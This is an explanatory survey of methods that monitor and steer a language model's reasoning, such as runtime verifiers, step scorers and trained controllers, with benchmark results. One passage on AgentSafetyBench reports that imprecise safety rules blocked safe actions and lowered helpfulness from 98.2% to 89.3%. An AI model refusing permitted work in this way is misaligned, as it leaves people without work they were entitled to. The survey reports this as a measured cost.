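A rule about a data limit needs one number, but the trace may contain pages of guesses and corrections. A state extractor, s, turns the trace so far into a short list of named values, such as the customer's account and the amount of data. A verifier, v, is a program that works only on these values, and it should give the same verdict as the rule:

v(s(trace up to step k)) = π(trace up to step k)

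If a value is missing, the verifier returns U. If it returns F, it also supplies a sentence of feedback about what went wrong.

Tool calls have a fixed format, so simple pattern matching can extract their names and arguments. For free text, the monitor forks the model. It copies the prompt and the trace so far, adds a short instruction, and has the copy write out the current state in a set format. Neither the instruction nor the copy's output enters the main trace.

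The first version of *interwhen* instead prompted the model to write its reasoning in a format that a program could read. Bhat and colleagues found that models then produced the structured steps mostly towards the end, often after the reasoning had finished. This fits Kwon and colleagues' finding that models follow instructions about their reasoning poorly. Forking avoids the problem because the main trace can take any form.

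### The correction loop

Once the verifiers exist, the system runs as follows.

1. The reasoner writes its trace as usual, while the monitor looks for markers such as blank lines, phrases like "But wait", and tool calls.
2. At a chosen marker, the monitor saves the position and a forked copy writes out the current state. The main run continues in the meantime.
3. The verifiers that apply to this state check it.
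4. If none of them returns F, the main run carries on undisturbed.
5. If one returns F, the monitor stops the main run, deletes everything after the saved position, adds the feedback and lets the reasoner continue.
6. The system allows five corrections. If another violation follows, it outputs "No solution".

The program deletes only what the reasoner wrote while the check was running. The mistake remains in the trace because it comes before the fork, where the copy had to read it. In the terms used earlier, this is an insertion, not a replacement, and it works only if the feedback leads the reasoner to abandon its mistake. On most tasks the feedback is in the reasoner's own voice and begins with "Wait". On programming tasks, the models followed it better when it came as a user message.

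Tool calls that write data are an exception to the parallel checking. If the model has already sent a refund, deleting the text of the call doesn't reverse the refund. The monitor therefore holds such a call until the verifiers have finished. Calls with reversible effects can run during the check, as Lara and Sharma explain in the recorded talk *Introducing Interwhen*.

With this design, a correct trace without write calls should take no longer than usual, although the forks still use computation. Bhat and colleagues did not compare running times, because their experiments shared servers and the load affected the speed. The claim of negligible delay is therefore inferred from the design.

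### A puzzle with one mistake

In the Game of 24, a player must combine four numbers into an expression equal to 24, using each exactly once. Suppose a model is given 1, 5, 5 and 5, finds that 5 × 5 − 1 = 24, and begins to write this as its answer.

At the next marker, the monitor gives a forked copy the start of a sentence that states the expression found so far. The copy completes it with "5 × 5 − 1", using about 20 tokens at most. A short program then evaluates the expression and counts its numbers. The value is right, but one of the fives is missing, so the verdict is F.

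The monitor deletes the write-up that the reasoner has begun in the meantime and inserts there a first-person message that the expression doesn't work, a number is missing, and the next attempt must use a different combination. The reasoner might then try fractions and find that 1 ÷ 5 is 0.2, 5 − 0.2 is 4.8, and 5 × 4.8 is 24.

The next fork extracts 5 × (5 − 1 ÷ 5), which uses all four numbers. Because this check settles the whole puzzle, the monitor adds a message that the expression is correct and ends the reasoning early. Across the 1,362 puzzles, interwhen cut Qwen3-30B's token use by 38% and raised its accuracy from 95.0% to 97.2%.

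Extraction for a maze is longer, at about 300 tokens. The forked copy lists the start, the exit and each move so far, with coordinates and a running count of left and right turns. A program replays the moves on the grid. If the path runs into a wall or a turn has the wrong label, the feedback identifies the faulty step.

Bhat and colleagues tested whether the feedback mattered by replaying saved traces with and without it and measuring the probability of the correct option among four. Feedback raised this probability by an average of 32.6 percentage points on the maze questions, but by only 7.9 points on SpatialMap, a set of questions about the relative positions of places. Most of the gain on the mazes came from the first correction, which raised the probability from 0.40 to 0.88. Later corrections added less, partly because the probability was already higher by then.

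### Turning a policy into code

No verifiers exist for most workplace tasks, so interwhen uses a leading language model to write them. The model reads the policy and a description of the task, picks out the rules and writes a checking function for each. It does this once, before the system goes into use. For the telecom policy, this took about 35,000 tokens and cost around $2.

In an example from Lara and Sharma, a retail policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method, and the language model turns this rule into a Python function. At runtime, the system fills in the function's variables from the customer's order and the model's proposed call. If the call contains the wrong payment identifier, the function returns feedback that a refund to that card isn't allowed, and the model can correct the call.

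The generated code may contain errors of its own. A stricter version therefore uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The language model writes a formal specification of the rule, a function that tests it, and a proof that the two always agree. For a rule that also permits refunds to a gift card, the specification and the theorem would be roughly

allowed(m) means: m is the original payment method, or m is a gift card

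check(m) = true if and only if allowed(m)

Lean accepts the function only if the proof is valid. The proof covers every possible payment method m, whereas ordinary tests cover only the cases that someone thought to try. If the code doesn't compile or the proof fails, the language model tries again.

The proof can't establish that the specification correctly expresses the policy. Suppose the policy allows a refund to a gift card only if the customer already has that card, but the specification allows any gift card. Lean would accept a proof that the function matches this specification, even though the function would approve refunds that the policy forbids. A person has to compare the specification with the policy. Bhat and colleagues did so for all 20 rules of the telecom policy and found no mismatch. The proof still reduces how much a reviewer has to read, because the specification is shorter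 than the full code.

With Lean verifiers, Qwen3-30B completed 83.8% of the telecom tasks, slightly fewer than the 87.7% it completed with Python verifiers, and used about 15% more tokens.

### What the guarantee covers

Bhat and colleagues call the system sound by design because it returns only answers that satisfy the verifiers. The claim holds for the policy only if the specification is right and the extractor has read the trace correctly.

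Extraction errors were rare in the tests. Of about 12,000 states extracted from maze traces, 5 were wrong and 15 were missing. Pattern matching made no errors on 14,587 tool calls, and a small language model made none on 398 values from users' messages. With only 398 cases, the model's true error rate could still be as high as about 0.75%. The tests involved well-defined items such as coordinates and account numbers. A logic puzzle needs up to about 500 tokens of extracted assignments, some of them tentative, which leaves more room for mistakes.

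A missing value makes the verdict U, so the reasoner continues as if there were no monitor, but a wrong value can hide a real violation or trigger a correction where nothing was wrong.

A simple probability model shows how much depends on recovery after a violation. Let d be the chance that a violation follows a compliant step, and r the chance that the model recovers from a violation at the next step. In the long run,

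share of compliant steps = r ÷ (r + d)

For two rules, Bhat and colleagues estimated d at 0.45. Without feedback, the language model never recovered, so r was 0 and the predicted long-run share is 0. With feedback, it always recovered, so r was 1 and the predicted share is 1 ÷ 1.45, or 69%. Real runs are short, and measured compliance rose from 62% without feedback to 100% with it. The formula predicts the direction of the change but not its size.

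### Checking the end, the steps or many branches

The tests covered eight benchmarks. Five have a fixed question and answer: Game of 24, Maze, SpatialMap, ZebraLogic and Verina. In ZebraLogic, the model works out from clues which person, pet or colour belongs to which house. In Verina, it writes programs and specifications in Lean. The other three involve tool calls and appear below.

One alternative to interwhen is to check only the final answer and start again if it fails. Another is Tree of Thoughts, which has the model propose several next steps, rates them, and continues from the most promising. The table shows Qwen3-30B's accuracy in per cent. Figures in brackets give the tokens used, as a percentage of the number plain reasoning uses.

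| Benchmark | Plain reasoning | interwhen, one attempt | Final check, up to four attempts | interwhen and final check, up to four attempts | Tree of Thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 95.0 | 97.2 (62) | 99.5 (106) | 99.5 (69) | 95.0 (937) |
| Maze | 88.5 | 97.7 (133) | 88.8 (100) | 97.9 (133) | 90.3 (746) |
| SpatialMap | 74.7 | 84.7 (153) | 74.8 (100) | 85.3 (154) | 75.6 (673) |
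| ZebraLogic | 95.5 | 98.5 (109) | 99.5 (109) | 99.9 (112) | 17.2 (861) |
| ZebraLogic, largest puzzles | 79.2 | 92.2 (103) | 97.4 (145) | 99.5 (117) | 1.2 (880) |
| Verina, programs | 56.1 | 71.6 (134) | 64.0 (216) | 76.5 (226) | 51.9 (1,682) |
| Verina, specifications | 25.4 | 37.0 (127) | 33.3 (270) | 42.3 (279) | 29.6 (1,825) |

When a program can fully check the final answer, as in Game of 24 and ZebraLogic, checking only that answer works almost as well as checking the intermediate steps too. On the largest logic puzzles, intermediate checks added two points of accuracy and saved some computation, because the model could repair a faulty attempt instead of starting again.

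On Maze and SpatialMap, the final check made almost no difference. It used no more tokens than plain reasoning, so it must rarely have led to a second attempt. The answer to a maze question may be just the number of right turns, which gives a verifier much less to check than the individual moves do.

Part of interwhen's gain on these two tasks may come from the format it requires. In an experiment from an earlier version, Bhat and colleagues prompted the model to lay out its steps in a fixed format, without any verifier. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 95.5% on Maze and from 74.7% to 83.3% on SpatialMap. Adding interwhen raised it further, to 98.7% and 86.1%. The normal version of interwhen also makes the model fill in such a format after it finishes reasoning, so comparing it with plain reasoning doesn't isolate the effect of the checks.

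On Verina, the verifier tests only whether the Lean code compiles, not whether it does the right thing, yet accuracy on programs rose by more than 15 points. According to Bhat and colleagues, the models rarely struggled with the logic of these problems but often made syntax errors in Lean, which a compiler catches.

The poor results of Tree of Thoughts are weak evidence about branching itself, because in these tests a language model rated the branches, while interwhen used exact programs. On the Verina tasks, almost all the ratings were the same, so they could hardly guide the search. In a poster for the ICLR 2026 conference, Bhat, Chanda and colleagues also object that methods like Tree of Thoughts artificially constrain how the model solves a problem. A fair test of that objection would give the branches the same verifiers as interwhen.

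Making several independent attempts is a stronger alternative. In the earlier version, the team counted a question as solved if any of four attempts was right, which assumes a perfect selector. Scored this way, the four attempts beat a single run of interwhen on five of the seven tasks, but they used four times the computation of plain reasoning. Such a selector is realistic for Game of 24 and ZebraLogic, because a program can recognise a correct solution.

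A smaller model, gemma-4-E4B, gained less from a single run with interwhen: its score on the largest logic puzzles rose from 23.4% to 29.2%. With up to four attempts and a final check, it reached 50.5% but used three times as many tokens as plain reasoning. Pointing out a contradiction helps only if the model can then find a better assignment. Similarly, Li and Goyal's models often failed to finish a problem from a correct start.

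Ordinary software can also solve these puzzles, since a program that can test every clue of a logic puzzle can usually find the solution by itself. The puzzles are useful for measuring whether steering works. The practical case for interwhen, however, depends on tasks where a program can check the rules but can't do the rest of the work.

### Customer-service tasks

τ²-bench is a benchmark in which a model handles customer requests by calling tools under a written policy. Bhat and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B on its 114 telecom tasks, mainly in a "solo" mode where the model works without a conversation with a simulated customer. They added three kinds of verifier. Policy verifiers come from the benchmark's written policy. Trace verifiers cover rules that the benchmark enforces but the policy leaves out. To find these, the team ran the model on ten training tasks, looked through the traces,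 added the missing rules to the policy and generated the code again. A completeness verifier lists the actions that the customer's request requires, and checks that the model has carried them out before it finishes.

| Verifiers | Tasks completed (%) | Tokens (% of plain reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 100 |
| Completeness only | 38.7 | 112 |
| Policy | 42.1 | 117 |
| Policy and trace | 71.1 | 97 |
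| Policy, trace and completeness | 87.7 | 97 |

The written policy alone accounts for about 10 of the 55 points gained. The largest gain came from the rules found in the ten training traces. The evaluation used different tasks, so the model had not already seen the answers. But the result depends on the environment having hidden rules that someone can discover by studying a few failures. A company that applied interwhen to its existing rulebook, without studying failures first, should expect a gain closer to 10 points.

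The feedback in these tasks may also include advice on which tool to call next, so some of the improvement could come from that advice and not only from detecting violations.

In the benchmark's "dual" mode, where the customer also takes part, completion rose from 24.6% to 55.3% with all three kinds of verifier, but the model still failed almost half of the tasks.

Replacing the extractor, the small model that reads values from the customer's message, with GPT-5.4 changed the results by at most 0.4 points. The developers of interwhen ran all of these comparisons themselves.

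### Tasks without checkable rules

Many instructions in real policies have no exact test. Bhat and colleagues give "respond as soon as possible" and "prioritize customer satisfaction" as examples. A programmer could replace the first with a two-minute limit, but the verifier would enforce that limit rather than the original instruction. A short program also cannot check whether a report is well written or whether an account of what would have happened under other circumstances is plausible.

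The rules are less exact in the remaining two benchmarks. In VitaBench's travel tasks, the model books hotels, trains and flights to meet a customer's request. One language model splits the request into separate constraints, such as a maximum price per night. Another keeps notes on the results of earlier searches, and a third judges whether each booking violates a constraint, is consistent with it, or can't yet be decided. These verdicts correspond to F, T and U, but the model reaches them without proof.

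AgentSafetyBench tests whether a model avoids unsafe actions under broad rules, such as not ignoring potential risks. For this benchmark, a language model reads the descriptions of the available tools and lists those to block, for example a tool described as deleting data without confirmation. This raised the share of safe outcomes from 48.8% to 58.3%. When the language model wrote new rules for each request, the share reached 72.3%. But helpfulness on tasks that could have been done safely fell from 98.2% to 89.3%, because imprecise rules usually block some safe actions too.

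Microsoft Research says the wider project aims to cover commonsense, medical and legal reasoning. A program can check parts of this reasoning, such as whether a dose exceeds a stated maximum. But whether a diagnosis fits the symptoms is a matter of judgement, and a Lean proof about the dose would not make the diagnosis more reliable.

Without a verifier, interwhen can still stop a model's reasoning early, by ending the trace once the same answer has appeared several times in a row. On the maze questions, this saved Qwen3-30B 32% of its tokens with no loss of accuracy. This is a best case, because Bhat and colleagues chose the number of repetitions for each task after seeing which saved the most. The method also can't correct a wrong answer, because a model may repeat it as steadily as a right one.

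The monitor needs another way to judge reasoning that no fixed rule covers before it can correct it. Process reward models, trained to score individual steps, could replace the verifiers in interwhen, but no such model exists for most real tasks.

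## How can a second model direct the reasoning?

A second model can judge reasoning that no fixed rule covers, though it makes more mistakes than a rule-based verifier. It can score several possible next steps so the system favours the better ones. It can also act as a controller that reads each step and instructs the reasoner how to proceed. In recent tests, scoring raised accuracy but needed far more computation. A small trained controller roughly halved the length of the reasoning and raised accuracy by a few points for most reasoners.

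### Scoring single steps

A process reward model reads a problem, the reasoning so far and the latest step, and returns a score for that step. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, treat the score V as a probability, namely the chance that the step is correct if all the earlier steps are. The score of a whole solution is then a product:

V(solution) = V(step 1) × V(step 2) × … × V(step T)

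Three steps that score 0.9 each give a solution that scores 0.73.

A step can be correct without bringing the model closer to the answer. Restating the problem, for example, earns a high score because it contains no mistake. Fadeeva and colleagues therefore trained another model to predict whether the reasoning would reach the correct answer. For each partial solution in the training data, they sampled ten continuations and used the share that succeeded as the target. Below, Q stands for the new model's prediction.

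### Search and reweighting

Scores can weight a vote among finished solutions, but this doesn't help if none is correct. Step-level search uses the scores earlier. In beam search, for example, the system might keep five partial solutions, sample five next steps for each, and continue from the five best-scoring results.

Reweighting leaves more to chance. Instead of always keeping the highest score, it makes high-scoring steps more likely:

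new P(s) = P(s) × exp(β × v(s)) ÷ (sum of P × exp(β × v) over all candidate steps)

Here P(s) is the probability that the reasoner writes step s, v(s) is the score of that step, and β sets the strength of the guidance. Suppose the reasoner would write "7 × 6 is 48" with probability 0.8 and "7 × 6 is 42" with probability 0.2. The scores are 0.2 and 0.9, and β is 3:

"48": 0.8 × exp(0.6) ≈ 1.46

"42": 0.2 × exp(2.7) ≈ 2.98

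Dividing each by their sum, 4.43, gives new probabilities of about 0.33 for the wrong step and 0.67 for the correct one. The correct step is now twice as likely as the wrong one.

At β = 0 the probabilities don't change, and at β = 10 the correct step has a probability of 99.6%. Stronger guidance also makes scoring errors more harmful. If the scorer swapped the two steps' scores, the wrong step would have a probability of 97% at β = 3 and more than 99.9% at β = 10.

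Fadeeva and colleagues multiply P by V to the power α, which is the same formula with v = ln V and β = α. When α = 1 and V is accurate, P × V is the probability that the reasoner writes the step and that the step is correct. In the example, the products are 0.16 and 0.18, so the new probabilities are 0.47 and 0.53. These are the probabilities that the reasoner writes each step, given that the step it writes is correct.

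Their method, verifier-guided self-consistency, does this without access to the reasoner's probabilities. It works as follows.

1. The reasoner proposes one next step.
2. The system accepts the step with probability (V × Q) to the power α. Otherwise it discards the step, and the reasoner proposes another.
3. If the system rejects five proposals, it picks one of them at random, favouring those with higher scores.
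4. The system writes five complete solutions in this way, and the most common answer wins.

Steps accepted at the second stage follow the reweighted probabilities exactly, because the chance of proposing and accepting a step is P times its weight. But at α = 1, the system fell back on the third stage for about 46% of steps, so the exact result applies to only slightly more than half of them.

### When the scorer makes mistakes

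Fadeeva and colleagues tested these methods with a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model as the reasoner and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model as the scorer. The table shows average accuracy over five benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and logic. The last two columns show the tokens written and the computation used per problem on MATH, a set of competition problems. One TFLOP is a trillion arithmetic operations.

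| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens | TFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unguided solution | 47.9 | 587 | 2 |
| Majority vote over 25 unguided solutions | 56.2 | 14,778 | 45 |
| The same vote, weighted by scores | 59.4 | 14,791 | 253 |
| Beam search on V | 46.0 | 19,837 | 339 |
| Beam search on Q | 58.7 | 12,337 | 211 |
| Beam search on Q, with a vote | 60.7 | 12,639 | 217 |
| Verifier-guided self-consistency, α = 1 | 59.5 | 10,138 | 195 |
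| Verifier-guided self-consistency, α = 10 | 63.1 | 15,179 | 290 |

Beam search guided by step scores used more than 100 times the computation of a single unguided solution and was less accurate on average. Accuracy rose from 70.6% to 77.4% on MATH, but the scorer was trained on data from the same collection of problems. On science questions, accuracy fell from 56.0% to 44.8%.

Choosing the step with the highest score tends to favor steps that an unreliable scorer has overrated. Suppose one in ten wrong steps gets a mistakenly high score. The chance that at least one does is 41% among five wrong candidates and 93% among 25. A wider search can therefore give worse results, as Fadeeva and colleagues found when they increased the number of partial solutions and candidates together. On the science questions, beam search using step scores began to get worse at about three of each.

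The type of score also matters. Beam search on Q was almost 13 points more accurate than beam search on V, perhaps because V also rewards safe steps that make no progress. Beam search on V generated the most tokens of any method in the table, which fits this explanation.

Verifier-guided self-consistency depends less on the choice of score. At α = 10, it reached 61.8% with V alone, 62.4% with Q alone, and 63.1% with both. Adding random noise to the scores generally lowered accuracy for all the guided methods, but this one stayed comparatively stable. It samples steps instead of always taking the highest-scoring one, and the final vote can override a mistake in one solution.

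Token counts understate the method's computation because the scorer is much larger than the reasoner. A majority vote over 25 unguided solutions generates about as many tokens but uses less than a sixth of the computation. The closest match in computation is twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which generates many solutions in parallel and repeatedly replaces low-scoring ones with copies of better ones. It used 288 TFLOPs and reached 57.5%, 5.6 points below verifier-guided self-consistency.

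All these results come from short solutions, which averaged 3 to 11 steps depending on the benchmark. Reasoning models can write hundreds of steps, many of them tentative, which gives a scorer more opportunities to make a damaging mistake.

### MetaCtrl's four actions

A controller does not need candidate steps. *MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller of 4 billion parameters that determines only how much more reasoning is needed. The reasoner is frozen, meaning its parameters never change.

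The reasoner writes its first step without intervention. After that, generation pauses whenever a paragraph ends with a full stop or a question mark. The controller receives the problem and the reasoning so far, and outputs one of four actions. For three of them, the software adds a fixed sentence to the reasoning before the reasoner continues.

| Action | Text added to the trace |
|---|---|
| continue | None |
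| fast_think | A request to keep to the essential derivation and avoid repetition |
| skip_think | A request to solve the problem directly, with as little reasoning as possible |
| stop_think | A statement that the reasoning is sufficient, and a request to conclude briefly and close the reasoning |

Even stop_think deletes nothing, and the reasoner can still write a short conclusion.

One test problem shows where such a controller can save text. The task is to find z + 1/z + z² + 1/z², where z is a complex number other than 1 and z⁵ = 1. Since 1/z = z⁴ and 1/z² = z³, the expression equals z + z² + z³ + z⁴. Adding 1 gives 0, so the answer is −1. Without a controller, the reasoner found this answer and then derived it again in several other ways, writing 7,043 tokens in total.

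The sentences MetaCtrl adds contain no information about the problem, so it can't give the reasoner a fact such as 7 × 6 = 42. But it also avoids a difficulty described earlier, that models often fail to use good guidance from a stronger model.

### Training the controller

Wen and colleagues trained the controller with GRPO on 7,500 mathematics problems, with DeepSeek's R1-Qwen-7B as the reasoner. For each problem, the two models together made eight attempts. The reward depends on the answer and, for correct answers only, on length:

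reward = 1 + 0.5 × e if the answer is correct, and −1 if it is wrong

e = (longest correct attempt − this attempt) ÷ (longest correct attempt − shortest correct attempt)

Lengths are in tokens written by the reasoner. Suppose three correct attempts take 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, and a fourth, wrong attempt takes 500. The values of e for the correct attempts are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the four rewards are 1.5, 1.25, 1 and −1, with a mean of about 0.69. MetaCtrl's version of GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of about +0.81, +0.56, +0.31 and −1.69. Training therefore favours the shortest correct attempt most strongly and discourages the wrong one, even though it was the shortest of all. Training adjusts only the controller's choice of actions.

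Much of what the controller learned from this training was to let the reasoner continue without intervening. Before training, on the hardest problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, it chose fast_think 86.9% of the time and continue only 0.6%. Afterwards it chose continue 77.2% of the time. During training, accuracy on the validation problems rose from about 79% to 87%, and the average length of the reasoning grew from roughly 1,100 to 1,550 tokens.

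It also used stop_think less often on harder problems: the share of stop_think fell from 15.0% at the easiest level of MATH-500 to 5.0% at the hardest.

### Accuracy and length under MetaCtrl

Wen and colleagues then used the same controller with four reasoners that were not used in its training. Each row of the table shows the average over four benchmarks: MATH-500, AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), and a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems.

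| Reasoner | Accuracy alone (%) | Accuracy with MetaCtrl (%) | Change in length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B (used in training) | 53.3 | 59.0 | −47.3 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 50.3 | 54.1 | −53.9 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 62.3 | 62.1 | −45.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0 | 70.5 | −50.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.0 | 74.1 | −53.7 |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different averages for R1-Qwen-7B, a gain of 4.7 points and a 53.3% reduction in length. The reduction is large either way, and it carried over to every new reasoner. On programming problems, the reasoning became 33% to 72% shorter.

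The gain in accuracy is less certain. R1-Qwen-32B gained nothing, and much of the improvement for the two smaller R1 models came from GPQA Diamond, where R1-Qwen-7B rose from 32.8% to 42.4%. A rival controller, ACTS, reached 40.9% with the same reasoner without shortening the reasoning. Wen and colleagues ran ACTS themselves but took other baseline results from earlier papers, apparently including those for the reasoner alone, so a difference in test conditions could account for part of the gain. On the 30-problem AIME 2024, an improvement from 50.0% to 56.7% amounts to two problems.

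MetaCtrl was also more accurate than two other methods at a similar length. CoT-Valve, which adjusts the reasoner's own parameters, cut R1-Qwen-7B's reasoning by 50.1% but averaged 48.0% on the four benchmarks, 11 points below MetaCtrl. The CoT-Valve figures come from an earlier paper. On AIME 2024, ACTS and MetaCtrl both used about 5,900 tokens per problem, but ACTS scored 36.7% and MetaCtrl scored 56.7%, a difference of six problems.

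Small changes to the reward or the controls also made a large difference. With four other reward settings, R1-Qwen-7B scored between 30.7% and 44.0% on AIME, worse than without a controller. Intervening only at words that signal a change of direction shortened the output by at least 65% but lowered accuracy on most benchmarks. Intervening every 300 tokens made the output longer. Adding a fifth action, which asked the reasoner to check its work, lowered accuracy and shortened the output less.

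Larger models did worse than MetaCtrl as controllers when Wen and colleagues gave several of them the same four actions but no training for the task. Over five benchmarks, R1-Qwen-7B averaged 58.0% alone, 62.8% with MetaCtrl, 55.2% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the controller, and 47.2% with GPT-5.6-Luna, which shortened the reasoning too aggressively. General ability is evidently not enough for a model to judge when another model has reasoned enough.

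The controller needs memory and has to read everything the reasoner writes, but the reasoner writes so much less that the total time falls. When Qwen3-8B and the controller shared one graphics processor, the average time for a GPQA question fell from 81 to 22 seconds. Across two reasoners and three benchmarks, the time fell by between 49.5% and 73.3%.

### Stopping when the reasoner starts checking

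In *TRACES*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) aim only to stop the reasoning at the right moment. To find when a model first has the right answer, they asked it for its best answer after every step. In traces that ended correctly, the models had the right answer after about a third of the steps on average. Many steps before that point restated the problem or recalled a definition ("constructive" steps, in the paper's terms). Afterwards, "evaluative" steps, which check the answer or state a conclusion, became more common.

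TRACES uses this change as a signal. A small classifier reads each step and labels it as constructive, evaluative or neither. The system keeps a running ratio:

R = constructive steps ÷ (constructive steps + evaluative steps)

If R stays at or below a chosen threshold for five steps in a row, generation stops and the reasoner has 100 tokens to give its answer. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and a trace has six constructive steps followed only by evaluative ones. R falls from 1 to 0.86, 0.75 and 0.67 over the first three evaluative steps. The third is the first of five steps in a row below the threshold, so the system stops after the seventh evaluative step.

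The classifier needs only the text of the trace, and it was fairly accurate on models and datasets outside its training data. However, it was trained on labels from GPT-4o-mini, and Belkhiter and colleagues did not compare those labels with human judgements.

On standard benchmarks, TRACES cut the number of tokens by 20% to 50% with small losses in accuracy. Simply asking the model to be brief can also save many tokens, so it is more useful to compare methods that save the same amount. With R1-Llama-8B on school mathematics, TRACES and two such prompts each saved about 42% of tokens. Accuracy was 79% with TRACES, and 77.5% and 75.4% with the two prompts.

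Accuracy fell more on harder problems, by 4% to 14% on the competition set BeyondAIME. The rule depends on the type of step, not on whether the answer is right, so it can stop a model that is about to correct its own mistake. In the main experiments, Belkhiter and colleagues applied the rule to finished traces instead of interrupting models as they wrote.

### Advice written for the problem

Fixed phrases and stopping rules can't suggest a new approach. *Cognitive Demand Steering for Adaptive Meta-Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Scoville, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the controller write its instruction to the reasoner freely. In one example, the instruction was to replace 1/z with the conjugate of z divided by 16, simplify, and find the maximum of the real part.

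The system needs no training and can run on closed models, because it works through ordinary requests. One language model performs every role. It first rates the problem from 0 to 5 on 16 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowledge of natural science, and keeps the four with the highest ratings. It then works in up to 12 rounds.

1. An evaluator reads the written reasoning and reports whether the problem is solved, how uncertain the result is, and whether the reasoning is going in circles or contradicting itself. It also lists missing facts and points to check.
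2. An assessor estimates how much of each demand remains.
3. A formula turns these estimates into a level of effort.
4. The controller writes one instruction, and the reasoner writes the next section.

The effort score is

E = 0.45 × (highest remaining demand) + 0.25 × (mean remaining demand) + 0.15 × 5u + 0.15 × 5r

where u is the uncertainty and r the risk of loops or contradictions, both between 0 and 1. If the remaining demands are 4, 3 and 2, u is 0.6 and r is 0.2, then E = 1.8 + 0.75 + 0.45 + 0.15 = 3.15, which means effort level 3 out of 5. The highest demand counts most, so one unsolved difficulty keeps the effort high.

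In a programming task to swap two pieces on a network without a collision, Gemini 3.1 Pro first chose a textbook algorithm that finds two separate paths. In a later round, the evaluator found that the pieces could also follow each other along a single path, swap places in a loop and return. The uncertainty rose to 0.8, and the system dropped the algorithm and eventually found a correct solution. The evaluator identified a particular error, which MetaCtrl's four actions cannot do.

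The table shows average accuracy (%) across six mathematics, science and programming benchmarks. Meta-Reasoner is an earlier system whose controller chooses among strategies such as backtracking and restarting.

| Model | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought prompt | Meta-Reasoner | Demand steering without the demand estimates | Full demand steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7 | 69.9 | 81.8 | 83.9 | 84.2 |
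| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.8 | 70.0 | 77.1 | 78.7 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.9 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 70.9 | 71.8 |

Demand tracking, which gives the method its name, accounts for less than one point of the gain, so most of it must come from the rest of the loop or from the extra computation. The version without demand estimates always worked at the highest effort level, but Scoville and colleagues don't report how many tokens either version used. They acknowledge that the separate calls for each role add significantly to the cost.

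Gemini 3.1 Pro also finished about 96% of the problems in a single round, so much of its improvement probably came from a more structured first attempt rather than from corrections along the way.

### A supervisor with a memory

A controller that judges each step separately may not detect that the reasoner keeps failing in the same way. *STAR-PólyaMath* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a supervisor that keeps a memory of every earlier attempt at a problem.

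Their system has three roles, all played by GPT-5.5 in the main tests. The Reasoner plans a solution and writes a report on each step. The Verifier can accept the report, challenge it, send the work back to an earlier step or propose a new plan. The Meta-Strategist supervises both and keeps the same conversation throughout. It decides whether to accept any proposal to abandon the plan, and it can list directions that the next plan must avoid. It can also forbid the Reasoner to run code when the Reasoner keeps calculating instead of thinking. Its instructions are to act like a doctoral adviser and not to solve the problem itself. An ordinary Python program carries out the decisions.

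One problem was to find a constant in an inequality. GPT-5.5 alone solved it in one of eight attempts. In the attempt that Wu and colleagues examined, it settled on a construction that gives 3/4, and the full system did the same at first. After three timeouts, the Meta-Strategist diagnosed the claimed bound as false, not merely unproved. It ordered a new plan and ruled out any approach based on 3/4. The next plan led to the correct answer, 1/2.

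The system scored 93.75% on MathArena Apex 2025, a set of 12 very hard competition problems, compared with 80.21% for GPT-5.5 alone. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, the system scored 88.69% and GPT-5.5 alone scored 70.83%.

To find out which parts mattered, the team removed them one at a time from a cheaper version that used GPT-5.2.

| Version | Apex 2025 (%) | Putnam 2025 (%) | Olympiad 2025 (%) |
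|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 13.54 | 76.04 | 58.33 |
| Complete system | 52.08 | 91.67 | 75.00 |
| No Meta-Strategist | 41.67 | 91.67 | 33.33 |
| Meta-Strategist without memory | 41.67 | 83.33 | 25.00 |
| No returning to earlier steps or replanning | 16.67 | 37.50 | 17.86 |

On these three sets, a Meta-Strategist without memory was no better than having no Meta-Strategist, so its value seems to depend on its memory of earlier attempts. The ability to go back or replan mattered even more. On the Olympiad problems, the system without a Meta-Strategist did worse than GPT-5.2 alone, which suggests that debate between a Reasoner and a Verifier can make results worse when nothing breaks a deadlock. However, the Olympiad has only six problems, and each version attempted them four times, so the exact differences are uncertain.

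### Gains at equal computation

A system that uses more computation should be compared with other ways of using the same amount. The table summarises what each of the five systems requires and how far its tests allow this comparison.

| System | What the second model reads | Control over the reasoner | Added cost | Result at similar computation or length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier-guided self-consistency | Problem, reasoning so far and each proposed step | Reject a step and sample again | A larger scoring model and many discarded steps | 5.6 points more accurate than twisted sequential Monte Carlo |
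| MetaCtrl | Problem and reasoning so far | Add text to the trace | A 4-billion-parameter model, but less total time | 11 points more accurate than CoT-Valve with R1-Qwen-7B |
| TRACES | Text of each step | End the trace and force an answer | A small classifier | 1.5 to 3.6 points more accurate than two brevity prompts in one test |
| Cognitive Demand Steering | Problem and written reasoning | Ordinary requests | Several model calls per round | Not tested |
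| STAR-PólyaMath | Step reports and the record of earlier attempts | Ordinary requests | About 24 model calls per problem on Apex 2025 | Not tested |

None of the versions in the table needs the reasoner's activations or probabilities, though Fadeeva and colleagues also tried a smaller scorer that reads the reasoner's internal states. The first three systems need to stop the model partway and continue from a chosen text, which the public interfaces for closed models generally don't allow. The other two work with closed models because they steer between requests, but they can't read or change any hidden reasoning within a request.

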